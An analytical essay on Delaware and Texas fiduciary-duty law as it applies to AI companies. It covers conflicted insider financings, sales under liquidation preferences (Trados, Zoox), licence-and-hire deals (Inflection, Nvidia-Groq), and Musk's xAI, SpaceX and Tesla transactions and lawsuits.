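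Another approach is to have an outside investor lead the round and the insiders buy alongside it at the same price. The outsider also wants to pay as little as possible, but it has no power over the directors it bargains with. This protection weakens if the insiders privately receive something extra, such as a consulting fee or a better supply contract.

If the insiders have to set the terms themselves, somebody independent needs to negotiate with them. Financier Worldwide's *Fiduciary duties of directors appointed by private equity firms* (2019) advises boards to include several directors without ties to the investor, to record the reasons for their decisions, and to consider a vote of the other stockholders. It also discusses *ODN*, a case in which a committee meant to negotiate independently may have failed to do so. The venture firm Oak Hill had invested $150 million in a technology company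 and wanted its money back. According to the complaint, the company sold businesses to build up cash, and a two-member committee negotiated only briefly before recommending a $45 million payment that left the company with $5 million. Laster refused to dismiss the case, partly because of allegations that the committee members favoured Oak Hill. Abstaining from the vote did not protect the three Oak Hill directors, because they were involved in the events that led to it.

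A company close to insolvency may have to accept expensive financing without a full search for alternatives. Strine acknowledged this in *Loral*, although the company in that case faced no such emergency. A board can avoid much of the problem by seeking financing while the company still has many months of cash and can turn the insiders down.

### Anthropic's notes and the November placement

According to NDTV Profit, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, may invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments. Fortune reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion payable immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. None of the reports on these arrangements mentions any allegation that they were unfair to Anthropic's other stockholders.

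A court would judge the terms of Amazon's convertible notes by what the parties knew when they agreed them. The notes Amazon held in October 2026 could convert at about $3.37 a share, and a month later the public paid $83, but Amazon had lent to a much smaller company that might have failed. If someone challenged the notes under entire fairness, the best evidence would be what unconnected investors were paying for Anthropic's stock at the time of the agreement, and whether anyone else would have lent on better terms.

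The $15 billion facility depends on milestones for computing capacity, but accounts differ on who must meet them. NDTV Profit says Anthropic must, while Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reads Amazon's quarterly report to mean that the credit becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity. If Cape Fear is right, a construction delay at Amazon could also delay its loan to Anthropic. That dependence would be dangerous for a company in Basho's position, but Anthropic still had about $132 billion in reserves at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. It could also make sense for Anthropic to borrow only as the capacity it must pay for becomes available.

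The private share sale in November is easier to assess. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold about 313 million Class N shares to seven chip and cloud companies. They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting shares. The public bought 1.127 billion shares, more than three times as many. A price that so many unconnected investors pay at the same time is about as good a market check as a company can get.

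Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50, which gave the seven companies a paper gain of about $8.9 billion. In the terms of the earlier example, Anthropic sold its shares for less than they turned out to be worth, and its existing stockholders bore the cost. But companies often price a public offering below the opening trading price to make sure they sell all the shares, and public buyers received the same discount. Anthropic had also raised the offering price above its original range of $70 to $78.

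A March agreement gave Google the right to take part in the offering by buying up to $10 billion of stock at the price the public paid. Any stock Google bought this way would reduce the amount of convertible notes that Anthropic could issue to it. An option at the public price is worth much less than one at a fixed price, because the holder does not profit if the stock rises in value before the offering.

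A fair share price does not guarantee that the investor's other contracts with the company are fair. Suppose a chip maker buys $5 billion of a developer's stock at the market price, and in return the developer agrees to pay $44 billion for chips worth $40 billion. The chip maker gains $4 billion from the overcharge. If a court had reason to review the deal for fairness, it would have to consider the stock purchase and the chip order together.

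### When an investor counts as an outsider

A court normally has no reason to review the fairness of a financing deal if the investor has no seat on the board and does not control the company. The investor's power alone does not give the company's directors a conflict of interest. They can refuse its offer without risking their seats, so the business judgement rule protects their decision, even if the company has few other sources of money or chips.

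Before 2025, a commercial relationship could count towards a finding of control. In *Basho*, Laster listed lending and being a key customer or supplier among the sources of influence a court could consider. Under the amended statute, Amazon's leverage over Anthropic as a lender, reseller and supplier cannot by itself make Amazon a controlling stockholder.

The analysis would change if an investor met one of the statute's tests for control, alone or as part of a group, or if most of the directors worked for the investor or had large personal holdings in it. Even an investor with no power over the board could be liable for knowingly helping a director breach a duty to the company, for example by getting the director to reveal the lowest price the board would accept.

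A single conflicted director would usually make less difference. If Spark Capital had taken part in the November placement, Yasmin Razavi, a partner in the firm, would have had a conflict, but the disinterested directors could still have approved the sale.

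## Selling a company, or licensing its technology and losing its staff

A sale can end the common holders' investment, whereas an unfair financing leaves them with a smaller stake. They are most at risk when the sale price is close to the total liquidation preferences, because the preferred holders then take nearly all of the proceeds.

### How a preference splits a board

Suppose the preferred holders of an AI developer can either take the first $800 million of any sale or convert their shares into 40% of the common stock. A buyer offers $850 million. If the board refuses, the company has a 40% chance of selling later for $3 billion and a 60% chance of selling later for $200 million.

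| | Sell now for $850 million | Later sale for $3 billion | Later sale for $200 million | Waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred holders | $800 million | $1.2 billion | $200 million | $600 million |
| Common holders | $50 million | $1.8 billion | Nothing | $720 million |
| Everyone together | $850 million | $3 billion | $200 million | $1.32 billion |

Waiting is worth $470 million more to the stockholders as a group, but it costs the preferred holders $200 million. If three of the five directors are partners in the preferred holders' funds and the other two are founders with common stock, the board will probably split three to two in favour of selling.

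At these prices, the common holders gain from waiting if the chance of the $3 billion sale is above about 3%. The stockholders as a group gain if it is above 23%, and the preferred holders gain only if it is above 60%.

The preference also affects how hard directors bargain. At sale prices between $800 million and $2 billion, every extra dollar goes to the common holders, because the preferred holders gain from converting only if the price exceeds $2 billion. A fund's partner on the board therefore has no financial reason to push a buyer from $850 million to $1.5 billion.

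The two classes could in principle strike a deal. If the common holders let the preferred stock convert into 57% of the company instead of 40%, the preferred holders would expect about $804 million from waiting and the common holders would still expect $516 million. But the two sides would have to agree on the odds, and each has a reason to misstate them. The company also needs cash while it waits, and the funds are free to refuse to provide more.

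### *Trados*: nothing for the common holders

Trados, a translation software company, sold itself to competitor SDL for $60 million in July 2005. The preferred holders had liquidation preferences of $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for the common holders. But the board had adopted a bonus plan that gave the first $7.8 million to managers and other employees. The preferred holders took the remaining $52.2 million, and the common holders received nothing.

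After a trial, Laster (2013) found in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* that six of the seven directors had a conflict. Three represented venture funds that held preferred stock. Sequoia Capital had chosen a fourth, who had invested in its funds and ran another company it backed. The other two were managers SDL was going to employ. Joseph Campbell, the chief executive, was due $2.34 million under the bonus plan, nearly ten times his salary, and the chief technology officer received about $1.1 million.

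The directors had not followed a fair process. Trados had just reported record quarterly revenue and profit, yet Campbell recalled that the board spent fifteen minutes on his plan for staying independent. The fund directors could not remember considering it. Sequoia's partner on the board had told his colleagues that he was not spending much time on Trados, and he explained at trial that his time was better spent on something new that might become the next Google. Many venture firms think this way because they depend on a few enormous successes, so they may sell a viable company that is growing too slowly.

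The bonus plan also reduced each manager's bonus by whatever he received as a stockholder, so the managers had little reason to bargain for the common stock. The stockholder vote did not protect the common stockholders either, because the preferred stock voted alongside the common and holders whom management considered friendly had 55.4% of the combined votes. Microsoft, which owned common stock, declined to support the sale because of what it stood to receive.

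The directors still won, because Laster concluded that under Trados's own business plan the common stock had no economic value before the sale, so its holders received the equivalent of what they already had. The funds had refused to invest more. Unpaid dividends of 8% a year kept adding to the preference, so Trados would have had to grow fast just to keep the common holders from falling further behind.

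The *Trados* result is in tension with *Nine Systems*, decided a year later, in which the court found a breach even though the price was fair. The finding that the common stock was worth nothing is also open to dispute. Stock in a company with any real chance of a large success is usually worth something, so the outcome depended on how a judge rated one business plan eight years after the sale. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (2013), Berger, who represented the directors, called the facts of the case common, but other boards can't assume that a judge will value their common stock at nothing.

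### Should directors favour the common stock?

Laster's opinion is best known for explaining whose interests the directors should have served. A board must honour the preferred holders' contractual rights. But where it has a choice, such as whether to sell, it should generally put the common stockholders' interests ahead of the interests that preferred holders have because of their special rights. Fiduciary duties protect preferred holders only when those holders rely on a right they share with the common stockholders.

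William Bratton and Michael Wachter, and separately Douglas Baird and Todd Henderson, think this leads to bad decisions and have argued that directors should maximise the combined value of the common and preferred stock. Suppose the chance of the $3 billion sale in the example were only 10%. If the company waited, it would be worth $480 million on average, far less than the $850 million on offer. But waiting would still raise the common holders' expected payment from $50 million to $180 million, so a board acting only for them would wait and put the preferred holders' money at risk.

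Jesse Fried and Mira Ganor read an earlier case, *Orban v. Field* (1997), as making the directors' duty depend on who controls the board, so that directors elected by the preferred holders could favour the preferred stock. Laster disagreed and read *Orban* as another case in which the common stock was worthless.

His main objection to a combined-value rule is that if directors must count the preferred holders' contractual rights, they should also have to count those of creditors, employees and customers. Directors would then have to solve several valuation problems at once, and they could defend almost any decision as good for someone. Preferred holders can also protect themselves in advance by negotiating, for example, a veto or a "drag-along" right that obliges other holders to support a sale. An engineer who joins a start-up and receives options has no such bargaining power.

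Sarath Sanga and Eric Talley test the *Trados* rule in *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* with a mathematical model that combines a start-up's capital structure, control of its board and its directors' exposure to liability. Conflict between common and preferred holders depends on the company's value on its own and its value to outside bidders, and in some cases both classes have reasons to make the wrong choice about a sale. This is also true in the earlier example. If the chance of success is between 3% and 23%, the common holders want to wait when the company should sell. If it is between 23% and 60%, the preferred holders want to sell when the company should wait.

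The critics seem right that a duty to one class of stockholders can't always produce the best decision. But the duty probably does less harm in practice than in theory, because funds often dominate the boards that face this conflict. A board full of fund partners is more likely to sell too early than to gamble for the engineers' benefit, and the court in *Trados* let such a sale stand.

### Paying people to agree

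Founders and managers can obstruct a sale even when they lack the votes to stop it, because the buyer usually wants them to stay. In *Carrots & Sticks*, Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried used hand-collected data on about 50 Silicon Valley start-ups sold in 2003 and 2004. They found that venture investors offered managers or common shareholders some inducement in 45% of the sales. These inducements averaged 9% of the sale price. Open coercion, such as dismissing a founder who resisted, was rare.

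In an earlier paper using hand-collected data on Silicon Valley company sales, Broughman and Fried found that common holders sometimes received money, usually a small amount, before the venture investors had recovered their full preferences. These payments were more likely where the common holders had more power to hold up the sale, which depended partly on the state of incorporation. California gives the common stock a separate vote on a merger, while Delaware by default counts all the voting stock together.

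This is useful evidence that stockholders negotiate departures from the preferences, and that legal rights affect how much they get. But the sample is small, comes from one region and follows the dot-com crash, when low prices made these conflicts unusually common. An inducement doesn't necessarily go to the people who lose from the sale. At Trados, the bonus plan took 13% of the price, and a former engineer with common stock got none of it.

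### A fund near the end of its life

The funds at Trados wanted to exit their investment and also held a liquidation preference. In *Manti v. Carlyle*, the plaintiffs claimed that a fund's wish for cash was itself a conflict. The private equity firm Carlyle controlled Authentix and sold it in September 2017 for $87.5 million plus up to $17.5 million more. The deal closed 17 days before the Carlyle fund's ten-year term was due to end.

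Davies' *Dual Fiduciaries* (2025) reports that four directors voted for the sale and one abstained. The director who abstained thought waiting a year would bring a better price. He also testified that a Carlyle nominee had described being under pressure to sell so that the fund could close and return its investors' money. The investor that had nominated the abstaining director sued after the vote.

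The court found after a trial that the Carlyle directors had no conflict. The fund could hold its investments past the deadline, and there was no evidence that its investors were demanding their money. After the sale, an advisory committee of its largest investors extended the fund's term by two years. The board also had a business reason not to wait, because it feared that the company would lose momentum. A plaintiff therefore cannot rely only on the deadline in a fund agreement, and has to show that the fund needed to sell and that this need put its interests in conflict with those of the other holders.

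### Zoox and the "dead zone"

Amazon bought Zoox, a developer of self-driving taxis, for $1.3 billion in 2020. The first $1.0717 billion went to noteholders and preferred holders, and the preferred holders would receive nothing more unless the price passed $2 billion. O'Melveny's *The Challenges of "Intermediate" M&A Transactions for Venture-Backed Companies* (2025) reports that the Court of Chancery called the range between those figures a "dead zone". A price near $2 billion would have more than quadrupled the common holders' payment, but most of the people with power over the sale would have gained nothing from the higher price.

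The common holders sued, and in June 2025 the court refused to dismiss their claims against six of the eight directors. Three of the six worked for preferred holders. A fourth, Carl Bass, sat on the committee that negotiated the sale and owned $1 million of Zoox's notes. The other two were the chief executive, Aicha Evans, and the co-founder Jesse Levinson, each of whom was to receive more than $5 million in bonuses and Amazon stock.

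The court also treated Evans's and Levinson's commitment to their work as a possible conflict. Evans had said in an interview that they "weren't looking for the biggest valuation" because this was a mission. During the talks, she had offered to use her influence with the preferred holders if Amazon would pay enough to cover their preferences. O'Melveny warns against reading too much into this, since the court did not tell founders to stop caring about their mission. The ruling still matters for AI developers, whose leaders often talk the same way. A chief executive of an ordinary corporation who turned down $7 billion to accept $5 billion from a buyer with better safety practices would have trouble justifying the difference to stockholders. A public benefit corporation's directors have more room to make that choice if it serves the benefit in their charter.

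Zoox had also promised its staff, other than the two management directors, up to 15% of the first $1 billion. The board had expected the noteholders and preferred holders to pay for this, but the three groups could not agree once the price entered the dead zone. Amazon settled the dispute by paying 30% of the cost, leaving 45% to the preferred holders and 25% to the common holders. The court dismissed the claim that Amazon had aided the directors' breaches, because its concessions had helped the common holders.

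These rulings concern only what the plaintiffs alleged. O'Melveny argues that under the 2025 version of section 144, Zoox could have avoided the suit by leaving Bass off the committee. This is probably a little optimistic because, although the other two members owned only common equity, the committee would still have had to meet the safe harbour's other conditions.

### Taking the technology and the staff

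Since 2024, several large technology companies have paid to license an AI start-up's technology and hired most of its engineers instead of buying the company. The start-up then continues with whatever is left. Globes' *עובדי החברה שנמכרה לאנבידיה במיליארדים* lists Google's deal with Character and Meta's with Scale AI among the examples, and attributes the structure to fear of a long antitrust review.

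The structure may also avoid a stockholder vote. A merger normally needs the approval of a majority of the voting shares, and section 271 of the Delaware statute requires the same for a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Judges read those words strictly. In *Hollinger* (2004), the Court of Chancery held that they mean essentially everything, and let a newspaper company sell assets worth roughly half its value without a vote. A company that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology and can license it to others, and its engineers' departure is not a sale because they are not its property. But a chip company that loses its designers may have little business left, and stockholders can argue that the licence and the hiring were really one sale.

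In a merger, the buyer pays the stockholders in the order set by the charter. In a licensing deal, the fee goes to the company, which owes tax on it, and the board decides what to do with the rest. The licensee separately pays the staff it hires. Charters often treat an exclusive licence of substantially all the company's technology as a liquidation that triggers the preference, but a non-exclusive licence may not count as one.

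Suppose the buyer in the first example splits its $850 million into $700 million for a licence and $150 million of its own stock for the engineers it hires. If the company has no past losses to set against the fee, federal tax at 21% leaves $553 million. If the charter treats the deal as a liquidation, the preferred holders take all of that. If it doesn't, and the board pays a dividend to all stockholders as though the preferred stock had converted to common, the preferred holders get $221 million and the common holders get $332 million. The preferred holders would probably veto that dividend, and the two classes would have to negotiate.

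The standard of review depends on what the licence does and who approves it. An ordinary licence falls under the business judgement rule. If the deal effectively sells the company, a judge might apply enhanced scrutiny. If most directors are going to work for the buyer, or belong to funds that receive something extra, the defendants have to prove that the deal is fair unless it qualifies for a safe harbour. A committee's approval can provide that safe harbour, but it can't replace a stockholder vote that section 271 requires.

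### Microsoft, Inflection and Reid Hoffman

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Reuters reported that Microsoft would pay Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. According to press reports, Inflection's investors would recover between 1.1 and 1.5 times their investment.

Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board a year earlier to avoid conflicts of interest, was a director of both Microsoft and Inflection. The two companies had opposing interests in the size of the licence fee that Microsoft would pay Inflection. Hoffman's venture firm, Greylock, had invested in Inflection, so it had an interest in how Microsoft's money was divided between investors and the departing staff. As a dual fiduciary, Hoffman could have abstained at both companies, provided he had not helped arrange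 the deal.

Suleyman had a simpler conflict, because he was taking a senior job at the company paying the fee. Neither conflict proves that the price was unfair. A modest profit for investors is a good result for a start-up that had struggled to find customers, but it is weak evidence of what employees with common stock received.

Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the deal amounted to a merger and cleared it. But antitrust law and Delaware corporate law use different tests, and stockholders have only recently asked the Court of Chancery to treat such a deal as a sale.

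### The suit over Nvidia and Groq

On 24 December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a licensing deal with Groq, which designed chips for running AI models. Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence and committed another $3 billion in Nvidia stock to the Groq staff who joined it. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion in a financing three months earlier.

Two former Groq engineers, Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, sued the company's directors and officers on 2 October 2026. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit*, written by a law firm sympathetic to the plaintiffs, sets out their allegations:

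- The deal transferred substantially all of Groq's assets without the advance vote that section 271 requires. According to Globes, the plaintiffs say that stockholders voted only months after the signing.
- The board did not look for other bidders first, form an independent committee or obtain an opinion that the price was fair. It contacted 36 other parties only after the technology and engineers had gone, and none made a compelling offer for what remained.
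- Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, negotiated with Nvidia while discussing their own jobs and pay there.
- Funds with ties to the board received warrants and rights to invest in the remaining business. Insiders' unvested stock vested early, while ordinary employees lost their unvested options.
- Groq later became a limited liability company and bought out its minority holders at a price that gave little or no value to the remaining business.

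The plaintiffs' allegations have not been proved. Groq called the suit "meritless" and said the deal had delivered exceptional value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. The plaintiffs concede that no Delaware decision has directly answered the question they raise.

Nvidia's accounts attribute $2.5 billion of the purchase to the technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, mostly the workforce and the technology's future development. This supports the claim that Nvidia was buying a working organisation. But the accounts also show that Nvidia acquired no customer contracts, existing products or shares, and the goodwill Nvidia recorded is not necessarily an asset that Groq sold under section 271.

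The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine doubts that the $3 billion for staff cheated the other stockholders, because buyers often pay key employees extra. At 15% of the total, the proportion is not unusual either. It was 13% at Trados and up to 15% of the first $1 billion at Zoox. Unlike in those deals, Nvidia paid the staff directly, so Groq's stockholders had no say over how much of the $20 billion went to these payments.

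The plaintiffs say that the structure cost stockholders about $3.5 billion because Groq had to pay tax on the licence fee, and 21% of $17 billion is about $3.6 billion. A conventional merger would have avoided that tax. But it might have taken a year or more to clear antitrust review, or failed to clear it, and a board could reasonably pay something for speed and certainty. An independent committee should have asked whether $3.5 billion was a reasonable amount.

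The later buyout may be the plaintiffs' strongest point. About eight weeks after Groq's successor raised $650 million, it raised another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. That looks bad for the defendants if the minority holders had received almost nothing for the remaining business. But the valuation overstates what the holders lost. It includes the $350 million of new cash and perhaps much of the $650 million, and by then the company had switched from designing chips to renting out computing power. Deducting both sums would still leave up to $2.5 billion for the business, and the defendants will have to explain why the buyout price reflected so little of it.

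## Deals between an AI developer and its leaders' other companies

Groq's executives allegedly negotiated with Nvidia while discussing jobs there. The conflict is greater when one person already leads both companies, because that person owes loyalty to both sets of stockholders, and a higher price benefits the seller's stockholders at the expense of the buyer's.

A leader usually has a financial interest in favouring one side of the deal. Suppose a founder owns 60% of an AI developer and 15% of a listed manufacturer, and the manufacturer buys the developer, which is worth $10 billion, for $12 billion. The founder gains $1.2 billion as a seller and loses $300 million as a part-owner of the buyer. The manufacturer's other stockholders lose $1.7 billion. If the founder owned the same percentage of both companies, the price would make no financial difference to the founder, who might still want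 the deal to rescue the weaker company.

When Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016, Elon Musk owned roughly 22% of each company, and SolarCity, which installed solar panels, was short of cash. Antonio Gracias, a private equity investor, sat on both boards, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its June share offering. Tesla agreed to pay about $2.6 billion in stock and did not form a special committee. After a trial, the Court of Chancery found in 2022 that Musk had been more involved in the deal than someone with a conflict of interest should be, but that the price was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023.

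### xAI's founding and early investors

Musk started xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, in March 2023. He was already running Tesla, which was building AI for self-driving cars and robots. Tesla was not a party to xAI's founding, so its board had no price to negotiate. Tesla's stockholders later complained that the board had done nothing to protect the company's interests. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes.

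In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in a stock deal that Musk said valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX was still private and did not announce how its board had approved the investment.

Tesla's stockholders voted in November 2025 on a non-binding proposal that Tesla invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion shares voted for it, 916 million voted against, and 473 million abstained, which Tesla's rules count as votes against. In January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion anyway. It said it was paying the same price as the other investors in the round, who included Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The matching price is good evidence that the price was fair, but it is a weaker market check than it looks because one of those investors, Antonio Gracias's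 firm Valor, has long-standing ties to Musk.

Tesla's investment became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI. The exchange ratio and a later five-for-one stock split imply that Tesla paid about $75.46 per xAI share. SpaceX used exactly that price for xAI two weeks later, so Tesla made no immediate profit or loss on the merger. At SpaceX's market value in early December 2026, the shares were worth roughly $2.8 billion.

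Tesla also sells to xAI, mostly batteries. SpaceX disclosed that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes its own contracts with Tesla as no worse for SpaceX than those available from unrelated companies, but it doesn't say this about xAI's contracts with Tesla.

### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX agreed to buy xAI on 31 January 2026 and completed the purchase two days later. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) gave xAI's stockholders 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each of their shares, and let employees take $75.46 in cash per share instead. SpaceX cancelled the xAI shares it already owned. Press reports valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

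SpaceX's directors approved the deal unanimously. xAI's "sole director" also approved it, and this must have been Musk, since he sat on xAI's board until the purchase. The agreement's recitals do not mention a special committee at either company or a separate vote by stockholders unconnected with Musk.

Like Musk, SpaceX director Gracias had an interest in xAI. His firm, Valor, had invested in xAI and was leasing it computing equipment under three contracts that require payments of about $20.2 billion over their lives. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees those payments. Valor would still profit if SpaceX overpaid on the leases, because funds connected with Gracias hold only about 4% of SpaceX's stock. The board does not list Gracias as an independent director. Its listed independent directors include Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google, whose AI models compete with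 Grok.

The main question about the price is whether xAI was worth $250 billion. Its holders received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had been worth $150 billion, that fifth would have been worth $230 billion, so xAI's holders would have gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's previous stockholders. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, with much of that revenue coming from Musk's other businesses. In June an investor letter, reported in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, questioned why SpaceX had not discussed testing whether xAI's assets had lost value, given staff departures at xAI and Musk's statement that the company needed rebuilding.

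However, outside investors had paid a similar price only weeks earlier. Negotiation by an independent SpaceX committee would have been better evidence, because investors in a financing round do not have to consider whether SpaceX's stockholders should own the company at all.

### The talks between SpaceX and Tesla

Musk announced on 20 October 2026 that SpaceX and Tesla had formed special committees to consider a merger. SpaceX's committee is evaluating a combination, while Tesla gave its committee the broader task of "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla's committee could presumably recommend a commercial partnership instead of a merger.

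SpaceX and Tesla have each set up a committee of directors to negotiate a possible merger (Singh, *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*). SpaceX's members are Roelof Botha, the former head of Sequoia Capital, and Randy Glein of the venture firm DFJ Growth. Tesla's are its chairwoman, Robyn Denholm, the former human resources executive Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, and Jack Hartung, formerly of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs are advising SpaceX, and Evercore is advising Tesla. Musk and the venture investor Ira Ehrenpreis sit on both boards, but neither is on either committee.

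All five members have long-standing ties to Musk, according to Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, which summarises a Financial Times report. This seems overstated for Hartung, who joined Tesla's board in June 2025. Botha was an executive at PayPal, which Musk co-founded, and Glein was an observer on SpaceX's board for about 17 years before becoming a director. Glein's firm has invested in SpaceX, which gives him a reason to bargain hard against Tesla. It matters more whether any of the five would refuse a deal that Musk wants.

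Musk says he is staying out of the negotiations, which he compared to kabuki theatre. One person close to the talks told the Financial Times that it would be naive to think the deal could happen without him. He also has a formal veto, because SpaceX's charter requires a separate vote by its Class B stock on certain mergers, and he holds more than 90% of that stock. Both committees therefore know they need terms he will accept.

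Musk's shareholdings give him a reason to prefer a low price for Tesla in a merger with SpaceX. He owns about 20% of Tesla and, leaving out shares he has not yet earned, about 40% of SpaceX. Investors and advisers expect Tesla's holders to need a premium of around 20%, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX and Tesla Close In on Merger to Consolidate Musk’s Empire*. At early December values of $1.9 trillion for SpaceX and $1.7 trillion for Tesla, that premium would give Tesla's holders about 52% of the merged company instead of 47%. The difference is worth roughly $164 billion. Musk would gain about $33 billion through his Tesla shares and lose about $66 billion through his SpaceX shares.

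A merger would also give Musk more power over Tesla's business. If Tesla's holders received SpaceX shares with one vote each, he would have roughly 70% of the votes in the merged company, compared with about 20% at Tesla today. Under Delaware law, courts would normally apply enhanced scrutiny to a transfer of control like this, because Tesla's other stockholders would have only one chance to be paid for giving up control.

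The deal needs approval from a majority of Tesla's outstanding shares. IBTimes UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees* notes that this differs from a majority of the stockholders unconnected with Musk. If his 20% counts, the deal could pass with just over 37.5% of the other shares. But unvoted shares count against the deal, and many small investors never vote, so the requirement is still hard to meet.

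On 3 December Denholm told Tesla's annual meeting that the committees were making progress but had not reached an agreement and might not reach one. The Standard's *Tesla and SpaceX race to finalize megamerger terms before Christmas* cites a CNBC report that the companies hoped to announce a deal before Christmas.

### The Tesla stockholders' lawsuits over xAI

If Tesla and SpaceX merge, the new company will inherit a dispute over whether Musk should have founded xAI separately at all. Tesla stockholders filed three derivative suits in Delaware in the spring of 2024. Michael Perry's, on 24 May, accused Musk of selling Tesla stock on inside information. The other two concerned xAI as well:

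- Rhode Island's public pension system sued on 10 June. It claimed that Musk had taken a business opportunity belonging to Tesla by founding and investing in xAI, and had hired Tesla employees to work for xAI and Twitter.
- The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other investors sued on 13 June. They added that Musk had diverted microchips from Tesla to X and xAI, and had used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products.

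Both complaints also accused Tesla's directors of failing to supervise him.

The claim that xAI was Tesla's opportunity depends on how closely xAI's business resembles Tesla's. Musk has often described Tesla as an AI company, and his 2024 statement about building products elsewhere suggests that Tesla could have built them. His best answer is that chatbots were a new business and that many of the researchers would not have joined a carmaker. When xAI hired one Tesla engineer, Musk wrote that the man would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. As for the chips, CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send X thousands of processors reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. If so, Tesla may have lost little from the diversion. But a court that found xAI was Tesla's opportunity could order Musk to hand over the stock he received for it, as Charles Guth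 had to do with his Pepsi shares.

No court has ruled on any of this, because Tesla moved to Texas. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery had cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package, worth up to $55.8 billion, after finding that he controlled Tesla for that transaction and that the process was unfair. Musk then called for the company to leave Delaware. Tesla's board appointed two directors to study the move, but one of them, Joe Gebbia, withdrew because of his friendship with Musk and a possible sale of a house to him, according to Zonebourse's *Joe Gebbia, administrateur de Tesla, dit avoir discuté de la vente*. That left Wilson-Thompson as a committee of one. (The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025. As Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission Of Musk's 2018 Equity Award* explains, it ruled only that cancellation was the wrong remedy, and did not decide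 whether Musk had been a controller.)

Tesla had announced the proposed move on 17 April 2024, along with a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be filed in Texas. Holders of 63% of the shares approved both on 13 June, a few hours after the third suit was filed. Tesla then asked the Delaware court to dismiss all three cases.

The plaintiffs in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* argued that they had followed the bylaw in force when they sued, which required them to use Delaware courts. Judge Bonnie David of the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that argument on 13 April 2026. She reasoned that stockholders have no permanent right to a particular court, because they buy their shares knowing that bylaws can change. She stressed that Tesla had announced its new bylaw on where stockholders could sue before anyone filed a case, and that it took effect before the defendants had appeared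 in court. Even Tesla's side accepted that a company might not be able to change courts after years of litigation.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had misled stockholders about the move and that Texas law was worse for them. David held that any deception about the move would not invalidate the bylaw, because nobody claimed that stockholders had misunderstood what the bylaw did. She declined to compare the two states' laws.

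The ruling makes sense on these facts, but stockholders could not vote for the move to Texas and also keep existing cases in Delaware. Price (2026) reports that the plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May, and Corso (2026) reports that they asked it in September to keep the cases in Delaware.

Even if the plaintiffs lose, Delaware's law on directors' duties will still govern the founding of xAI. Section 266(e) of the Delaware statute preserves the law that applied before a company left the state, and Tesla conceded the point. A Texas judge would therefore have to apply Delaware's rule against taking corporate opportunities, although Tesla could argue that Texas procedure applies. A merger with SpaceX could be a bigger obstacle, because the claims belong to Tesla and people who no longer own Tesla stock usually cannot pursue a derivative suit. Tesla's committee therefore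 has a reason to value the claims and ask SpaceX to pay for them.

### How Texas treats conflicted deals

Texas law governs the merger talks and Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI. Texas rewrote its rules in May 2025, two months after Delaware, through Senate Bill 29, which put the business judgement rule into statute for listed companies and for private companies that opt in.

| | Delaware | Texas, for a listed company |
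|---|---|---|
| Approval by informed, disinterested directors | Protects most conflicted deals, but a controller's deals have to meet stricter conditions | Protects deals with directors and officers, with no separate requirements for controllers |
| If nobody disinterested approved the deal | A director or controller who profited may have to prove that it was fair | A stockholder seeking damages from a director or officer has to prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law |
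| Whether committee members are independent | A judge decides if somebody sues | The company can ask the Texas Business Court to decide in advance |

Suppose a listed AI developer buys a data centre worth $4 billion from its chief executive for $5 billion. The chief executive sincerely thinks the price is right, and no disinterested person approves the deal. In Delaware, the chief executive would probably have to repay the extra $1 billion, because an honest belief does not make a price fair. In Texas, a stockholder who sued would probably fail to recover damages without evidence that the chief executive knew the deal was wrong. A Texas judge might still cancel the contract, but there are few decisions under the state's new statute.

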